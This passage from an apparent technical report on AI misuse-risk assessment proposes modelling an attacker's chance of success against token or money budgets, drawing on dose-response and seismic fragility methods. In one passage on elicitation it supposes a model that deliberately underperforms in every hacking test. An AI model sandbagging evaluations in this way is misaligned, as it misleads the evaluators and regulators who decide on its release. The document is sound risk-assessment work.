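0.107 / (0.107 + 1) = 9.7%

and the chance of a success in 20 real attempts falls to 9.6%. In case A, ten failures would be fairly likely (35%) and would change nothing, because the assessor already knew the rate. The chance of success in 20 real attempts would still be 88%.

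Ten test attempts are worth paying for in case B, because they will move the estimate to either 99% or about 10%, which could easily change a decision about release. In case A, the money would be better spent on safeguards, or on learning something else, such as how many people would try.

The drop to 10% assumes that the testers get as much out of the model as attackers could. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the testers' scaffold makes success impossible even for a model that can do the attack, and that attackers would use a better one. Ten failures then lower the probability that the model can do the attack only to 27%, and a hundred lower it only to 23%, because a bad scaffold makes every attempt fail whether or not the model is capable. The testers would learn more by building another scaffold than by running more attempts.

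This ignorance about elicitation affects every estimate that relies on the same tests. Suppose an assessor puts the risk from each of nine kinds of attack at $100 million a year, but each estimate has a 20% chance of being too low because poor elicitation has hidden a true risk of $500 million. If the errors were independent, all nine estimates would be too low only about once in two million cases. If the errors shared one cause, such as a model that deliberately underperforms in every hacking test, all nine would be too low 20% of the time, and the total risk would then be $4.5 billion a year instead of $900 million. Murray and colleagues expect that the probability of poor elicitation would outweigh every other input in a risk model that included it, but their own calculations assume that the tests are accurate.

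## How can a risk model use a curve of success against effort?

A success rate holds for one level of effort, but the people who might misuse a model differ enormously in how much they can spend. A risk model can allow for this by using a curve instead of a single rate. The effort-response curve is

F(e) = P(an actor who spends effort e gets at least one success and recognises it)

F resembles the cumulative success curves of McFadyen and colleagues, but those describe one run, while F covers everything the actor tries. F leaves out successes that the actor overlooks. If a model succeeds in 30% of its attempts and the actor recognises half of the successes, the chance of a usable success within ten attempts is 80%. It would be 97% if the actor recognised them all. Recognising successes may get easier. In a small pilot by McFadyen and colleagues, a language model chose among a run's answers,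 and on some benchmarks this recovered much of the performance that models lose when they have to settle on one answer.

METR notes that effort can be measured in money, tokens or time, and that the measure should ideally include all the resources used, such as those for running experiments. Tokens are the easiest to reproduce in a test. Money allows computing, equipment and skilled labour to be added together, though prices change. An intruder whom defenders will soon notice may be limited mainly by the number of attempts, and someone in a laboratory by weeks of work. None of these units captures skill well, because a novice can't always buy what an expert knows, so novices and experts need separate curves.

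### Curves for poisons and earthquakes

For many years, regulators judged how toxic a substance was by the highest dose at which a study had found no harm. That dose depends on which doses the researchers tested, and a small study is more likely to miss an effect and make the substance look safer. The finding that a model never succeeded with 10 million tokens has both weaknesses.

The US Environmental Protection Agency now prefers to fit a curve where the data allow it, and EPA's *Benchmark Dose Technical Guidance* (2012) sets out the steps. The assessor fits a curve of harm against dose, chooses a level of response near the low end of what the study could detect, and finds the dose at which the curve reaches it. The assessor then takes the lower end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval for that dose, and extrapolates from there to the doses that people actually encounter. For effects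 that an animal either has or lacks, such as a tumour, EPA recommends always reporting the dose that gives an extra risk of 10%, which is near the limit of what most cancer studies can detect. Extra risk allows for harm that would have happened anyway:

extra risk = (P(d) − P(0)) / (1 − P(0))

P(d) is the risk at dose d and P(0) is the risk without the substance. If 5% of untreated animals get tumours, an extra risk of 10% means that 14.5% of treated animals do. For AI, P(0) would be an attacker's chance of success without the model, and the same steps would give the smallest budget at which the model might plausibly create an extra risk of 10%.

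Researchers who study infections have had their own version of the argument between yes-or-no properties and rates. One theory holds that every infection requires a minimum dose, below which nobody falls ill. The rival theory holds that any single organism can start an infection, with a small chance r of doing so. If the number of organisms a person takes in varies at random around an average of d, the chance of infection is

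P(d) = 1 − exp(−r × d)

When r is small, this is nearly the formula for repeated attempts. With r at 1% and an average dose of 100 organisms, it gives 63%, which is also the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts at a 1% success rate. *Dose-response relationships for environmentally mediated infectious disease transmission models* also describes a version in which r varies, much as a model's success rate varies between tasks. According to *Transmission and dose–response experiments for social animals*, the evidence generally favours organisms acting independently, though researchers have tried to test this directly in only a few cases. *Advancing risk assessment* reports that biologists consider the single-organism theory more plausible than a fixed threshold.

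Both theories seem to apply to AI attacks. A single attempt can have something like a minimum dose, since no model that AISI tested finished The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens. Each attempt also has its own chance of success. A curve that leaves out the minimum would predict some successes among a large group of poorly funded attackers, even though none of them could succeed.

Earthquake engineers deal better with ignorance. For each part of a nuclear plant, they draw a fragility curve, which gives the probability that the part fails at each strength of ground shaking. The International Atomic Energy Agency, or IAEA, describes the shaking that a part can withstand as a median value multiplied by two random factors. One factor is for randomness, because nobody can predict the exact motion of a future earthquake however long they study it. The other is for ignorance, for example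 about how stiff the building is, which more testing could reduce. In AI terms, with m as the budget at which the chance of success is 50%, the formula becomes

F(e) = Φ((ln(e / m) + z × β_U) / β_R)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, β_R is the amount of randomness, and β_U is the amount of ignorance. Randomness sets the slope of the curve. With almost no randomness, the curve is close to a step, and the model almost always succeeds above a certain budget and almost always fails below it. Ignorance sets how far left or right the whole curve might lie. The value of z picks one of these possible curves, with z = 0 giving the middle one and z = 1.645 giving a curve that the assessor is 95% sure is at or above the true one.

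Suppose m is 50 million tokens, β_R is 1 and β_U is 0.8. At 10 million tokens, the middle curve gives a 5% chance of success, with a 90% range of 0.2% to 38%. An assessor who needs one number can combine the two kinds of uncertainty into a composite curve with a spread of √(β_R² + β_U²), or 1.28. The composite gives 10%, about twice the middle estimate, because the true chance could be many percentage points above 5% but at most five below it.

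Engineers also use a single number that accounts for both kinds of uncertainty. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) describes it as the 95% confidence estimate of the level at which the probability of failure is 5%. In the example, that is 2.6 million tokens, so the assessor is 95% confident that the model's chance of success is no more than 5% up to that budget. If more testing halved β_U, the figure would rise to 5 million, so a developer that tested more could justify a higher limit. The NRC also describes a shortcut, which is to find the level where the composite curve reaches 1%, here 2.5 million tokens.

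*Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security* cites a 1989 proposal to describe a system by the probability that it allows a breach at each level of threat. This is similar to a curve of an attacker's success against effort, but it describes the defender's system rather than the attacker.

### From test runs to a curve

Suppose testers run a model ten times on one task with a limit of 50 million tokens. It succeeds three times, after 8, 20 and 40 million tokens. Two runs give up at 15 million, a server fault stops one at 10 million, and four are still working at the limit. The two that gave up would not have succeeded with a larger budget. The other five unsuccessful runs might have succeeded if they had continued, and statisticians call such runs censored.

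Competing-risks analysis, the method for such data, goes through the runs in order. One of the ten succeeds at 8 million tokens, so the estimated success rate is 10%. The fault then removes one run, leaving eight. Two of the eight give up, so the estimated share still working falls from 90% to 67.5%. One of the remaining six succeeds at 20 million tokens, which adds a sixth of 67.5%, or 11.25 points, to the success rate. One of the last five succeeds at 40 million, adding another 11.25 points and bringing the estimate to 32.5%.

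Simpler methods give different answers. Counting every run without a success as a failure gives 30%. Treating the two runs that gave up as unfinished gives 40%, which is too high. Counting only the runs that finished by themselves gives 60%. By the fuller method, an estimated 45% of runs would still be working at 50 million tokens, so a larger budget alone could raise the success rate of a single run to 77.5% at most.

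*Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (Jiang, Fang and Yu, 2026) applied this approach to ten model set-ups on 2,787 competition mathematics questions, with a limit of 4,096 tokens. The weaker models' failures were mostly wrong answers, while the stronger models' failures were more often unfinished answers, with one exception. A low token limit is therefore likely to hide more of a strong model's ability than of a weak one's.

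Jiang and colleagues also tried to predict success within ten attempts. At 512 tokens, they put their predicted single-attempt rates into the formula for independent attempts and got an average of 90%, but the models solved 51% of the questions. When they corrected the predicted rates and allowed the true rates to vary between questions, the prediction fell to 52%. An F that covers several attempts needs the same correction.

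The next step is to fit a smooth curve. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. Its success rates rise roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so a straight line on that scale is the obvious choice. But the line through these two points falls below zero under about 1 million tokens and would eventually exceed 100%. A bounded curve avoids both problems:

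p(t) = c / (1 + (m / t)^β)

Here p(t) is the chance that one run succeeds within t tokens, m is the budget at which the curve reaches half its ceiling, β is its steepness, and c is the ceiling. If c is 40%, the model will never solve the other 60% of tasks, whatever the budget. All three of these curves fit AISI's example exactly:

| Tokens per run | Straight line | Bounded curve, ceiling 100% | Bounded curve, ceiling 40% |
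|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 10 million | 17% | 13% | 16% |
| 50 million | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 500 million | 48% | 66% | 39% |

The choice of curve makes little difference between the two measured points, but at ten times the largest measured budget the estimates differ by up to 27 percentage points, and more careful fitting would not narrow the gap. Jiang and colleagues model only the range they observed, which seems the right default. An assessor who must estimate beyond that range could report a range of success rates, starting from the rate at the largest measured budget, since more tokens shouldn't hurt someone who can stop early. AISI hopes for methods that predict the results of long runs from short, cheap ones, but such methods would first need to be checked against some long runs.

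Some evidence suggests that success rates can hit a ceiling as effort increases. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), one model regularly reached its token limit on the Cybench hacking puzzles, yet a much larger budget barely improved its success rate. *Multi-Agent Penetration Testing AI for the Web* (2025) found that failed attempts at 104 hacking challenges tended to use more tokens, time and money than successful ones, and suggests that the agent may be able to solve some challenges and not others. This second result is weaker evidence than it looks, because successful runs stop at the goal, so failed runs would tend to use more of all three even if every challenge were solvable.

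The curve also needs an uncertainty band. A common method is the bootstrap, in which the assessor draws a new set of tasks at random from the original set, allowing repeats, refits the curve, and does this a few hundred times to produce a family of curves. Jiang and colleagues kept all the answers to a question together when they drew new sets. In the risk calculation, the assessor should draw a whole curve from the family each time rather than a separate value for each budget, since a model that does better than expected at 2 million tokens will probably do better at 50 million too.

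A related method bounds the effort needed instead of the chance of success. *How Efficient Is Your Agent?* (2026) uses censored runs to calculate upper bounds on the number of steps an agent needs to complete a task. An upper bound is useful for planning a budget, but the lower bound matters more for estimating danger, as it does in toxicology, because it shows how little effort an attacker might need.

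### Cost per success

An attacker who can keep retrying may care less about the success rate than about the total cost. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* proposes dividing the cost of all runs by the number of successes. On one hacking challenge, a model succeeded in 1.7% of runs at $3.81 each, or $224 per success. On another, it succeeded in 4.16% of runs at $40.18 each, or $965 per success. Irregular argues that testers should treat such challenges as practically solved.

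These figures are averages, so a particular attacker may have to spend more. Someone who spends $224 on the first challenge has about a 37% chance of not succeeding, and would need to spend about $670 in total for a 95% chance of at least one success.

Cost per success usually falls and then rises as the limit on each run increases. Suppose 20% of runs at a task succeed after 10 million tokens, another 20% succeed after 20 million, and the rest never succeed:

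| Limit per run | Success rate | Average tokens used per run | Tokens per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 0% | 5 million | No successes |
| 10 million | 20% | 10 million | 50 million |
| 20 million | 40% | 18 million | 45 million |
| 100 million | 40% | 66 million | 165 million |

The cost per success is lowest at an intermediate limit, because a lower one stops runs that were about to succeed and a higher one spends more tokens on runs that never will. AISI and Irregular both found this pattern on difficult challenges. Testers looking for the most a model can do should set a high limit, but they will then overestimate what an attacker has to pay. On the $965 challenge, successful runs cost only $7.15 on average. If every success had cost less than $10, an attacker who stopped each run at $10 would have paid at most about $240 per success.

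If a model never succeeds, testers can't measure its cost per success, but they can use their spending to set a lower bound. By the rule of three, if they have spent $10,000 on equal attempts without a success, they can be 95% confident that a success costs at least about $3,300 on average. If they stopped after $2, the bound is only 67 cents. Irregular asks testers to report this spending for this reason.

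### Adding up the actors

To use the curve, an assessor sorts the people who might misuse a model into groups by how much effort they could make, and adds up the expected harm:

expected harm = sum over groups of (number of actors × F(their effort) × harm per successful actor)

In AISI's example, suppose that 1,000 actors can each afford one attempt with 2 million tokens, 50 can each afford one attempt with 50 million, and two can each afford ten attempts with 50 million tokens per attempt. For simplicity, assume that every actor can tell when an attempt has succeeded.

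| Actors | Effort of each | Chance of success | Expected number who succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | One attempt, 2 million tokens | 5% | 50 |
| 50 | One attempt, 50 million tokens | 30% | 15 |
| 2 | Ten attempts, 50 million tokens each | 97% | 1.9 |

About 67 actors succeed. A yes-or-no input gives 1,052 if the answer is yes and none if it is no.

The 97% figure is correct only if the ten attempts are independent. If the outcome depends entirely on something that stays the same across attempts, such as whether the target has a weakness the model can find, the chance of success after ten attempts is still 30%. The bounded curve with a ceiling of 40% falls between these cases, because on that curve the model succeeds 75% of the time against 40% of targets and never against the rest. Ten attempts at one target therefore raise the chance of success to 40%.

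Whether attempts are independent or correlated barely changes the total number of successes, since it affects only two actors, but it may change the total harm a great deal. Suppose a success does $100,000 of damage in the large group, $1 million in the middle group and $50 million in the best-funded one. The expected harm is $50 million if attempts are fully correlated and about $117 million if they are independent, of which $97 million comes from the two best-funded actors. The formula also counts at most one success per actor. If each of the ten attempts could do separate damage, the assessor should use the expected number of successes, which is three per actor.

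The attacker's plan also matters. Someone with 50 million tokens could make 25 short attempts instead of one long one. If a short attempt had a 5% chance of success against every target, 25 of them would have a 72% chance of at least one success, compared with 30% for the long attempt, so F should reflect the better plan.

To estimate the harm that the model adds, the assessor subtracts the successes that would have happened anyway. If the three groups would have succeeded 1%, 10% and 50% of the time without the model, that is 16 successes, so the model is responsible for about 51 of the 67.

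The curve could also improve the expert surveys behind existing risk models. Murray and colleagues' main question to their simulated experts specifies an attacker, a target and a step of the attack, but no token budget. Adding one would let the experts give different answers for a lone criminal and a well-funded group.

### What moves the curve

Tokens get cheaper over time, so a curve of success against money moves to the left even if the model doesn't change. Irregular gives the example of a challenge that costs $500 to solve today and perhaps $50 in a year. If prices fell tenfold, each of the 1,000 poorly funded actors could afford 20 million tokens. On the three curves through AISI's example, each actor would then have a 19% to 23% chance of success, so the group would produce about 190 to 230 successes instead of 50. Price changes don't affect a curve against tokens, so it makes sense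 to measure success against tokens and convert to money using prices at the date of the assessment.

Better scaffolds can also reduce the tokens needed for a success, or they may raise the ceiling by making new tasks possible. New models can do either too, and McFadyen and colleagues traced their gains mainly to reach and reliability. Reducing the tokens needed, which moves the curve to the left, helps poorly funded actors most, while raising the ceiling mostly helps actors who were already near the old one. An assessor who expects both changes should update more than one number in the formula.

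### Real attempts and test attempts

A failed attempt in a test costs only money, but against a real target it may alert the defenders, lead to a prosecution or permanently close off a route. Irregular therefore recommends cost per success mainly for modelling criminals who attack many systems and can tolerate failures. For a state agency attacking one well-guarded system, it considers the chance of success within a few tries more informative. If each failure by the two best-funded actors carries a 30% chance that the defenders shut them out, their chance of success within ten attempts falls from 97% to 59%.

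Extra attempts raise the chance of success faster when an intruder keeps partial progress. For a task with k stages, each with a small success rate p, Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues put the chance of finishing within B attempts at individual stages at about B × p^k if each failure erases all progress, and about (B × p)^k / k! if no progress is lost. On a four-stage task, doubling the number of attempts doubles the chance in the first case and multiplies it by 16 in the second. If testers start every attempt from scratch, their curve can't show which case applies to a real intruder.

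Real targets are also better defended than most test networks. Nuclear engineers face a similar gap between design calculations and real plants. In the scaling method that the IAEA describes, they multiply the design value by a correction factor for each important difference, and each factor has its own randomness and ignorance. A risk assessor could adjust test results in the same way. Suppose the assessor thinks defended networks require about four times as many tokens as the test network, and that attackers will find a scaffold that halves the number. The median budget then rises from 50 million tokens to 100 million. If the ignorance about the two corrections is 0.7 and 0.5 on the same scale as β_U, the total ignorance rises from 0.8 to √(0.8² + 0.7² + 0.5²), or about 1.17.

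The budget at which the assessor can be 95% confident that the chance of success is at most 5% then rises only slightly, from 2.6 million to 2.8 million tokens. The network is probably harder to break into, but the assessor knows less about it, and the two effects nearly cancel out. The method assumes that defences only increase the effort needed to break in. If some defences stop the model altogether, they lower the maximum success rate, and a larger budget cannot make up for that.

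### Thin data and false precision

One reasonable objection is that nobody has the data for any of this. Jackson and colleagues report that workshop participants regarded benchmarks as better evidence that a capability exists than of how likely or damaging its use would be. Incident records rarely mention whether the attackers used AI. Risk models usually treat their inputs as independent without good reason, and a model with ten inputs has 45 pairs that might be correlated. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that some testers get far less time to study models before release than they used to.

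A curve doesn't require much more testing than a single score, since one long run also gives results for every smaller budget. Testers mainly need to record when successes happened and why failures ended. A yes-or-no input relies on the same limited data without showing how limited they are. But critics are right that an uncertainty band from repeated test runs reflects only uncertainty about performance on the test. Unless the assessor separately adds uncertainty about real targets and attackers, the band will be much too narrow.

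Reporting only the figure of 67 successes would be misleading, because it looks more precise than it is. Suppose the 5% and 30% came from 20 attempts at each budget, with one success at the lower budget and six at the higher. The 95% interval for the lower rate is then 0.1% to 25%, so the 1,000 poorly funded actors could produce anywhere from one success to about 250. The calculation still shows that the short attempts are the ones to repeat, since they contribute most of the uncertainty and are cheap to run. If 400 of them produced 20 successes, the interval would narrow to about 3% to 8%, or roughly 30 to 76 successes. Those attempts would cost about $1,000 at the highest cost per token that AISI's figures for long runs suggest. The biggest unknown would then probably be the number of actors, which no test of a model can measure.

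Toxicologists fit similar curves of response against dose even when they lack a biological model, which EPA calls "largely a curve-fitting exercise". For studies that can't support a curve, EPA keeps the older method of looking for a dose with no observed harm. It has no general rule for choosing the level of response on which to base an assessment, so assessors have to justify each choice. Using curves this way is harder for AI in one respect, because models and scaffolds change between the study and the assessment, while a chemical doesn't.

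Some people also question nuclear risk assessments, because the estimated frequency of an accident can span a factor of 1,000 or more when assessors carry all the uncertainties through the calculation. Even a range that wide may help a regulator compare two plants or choose which weakness to repair first.

A risk model sometimes needs only a yes-or-no gate. METR observes that a single score will do if performance hardly changes with spending. GPT-6.2 Astra never failed at Zero Energy, so a model loses little accuracy by entering "yes" for an actor with a few hundred dollars and a similar target. A gate can also work when one success serves everyone, as when someone finds an exploit and publishes it, because the main question is then whether anyone can find it.

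A yes-or-no gate is also enough if the decision would be the same across the uncertainty band. A company that would add safeguards whenever it expected more than ten successes would add them whether the estimate was 30, 67 or 1,052. A gate is not enough for deciding how much to spend on those safeguards, because entering "yes" would overstate the number of successes in the example by a factor of about 16.
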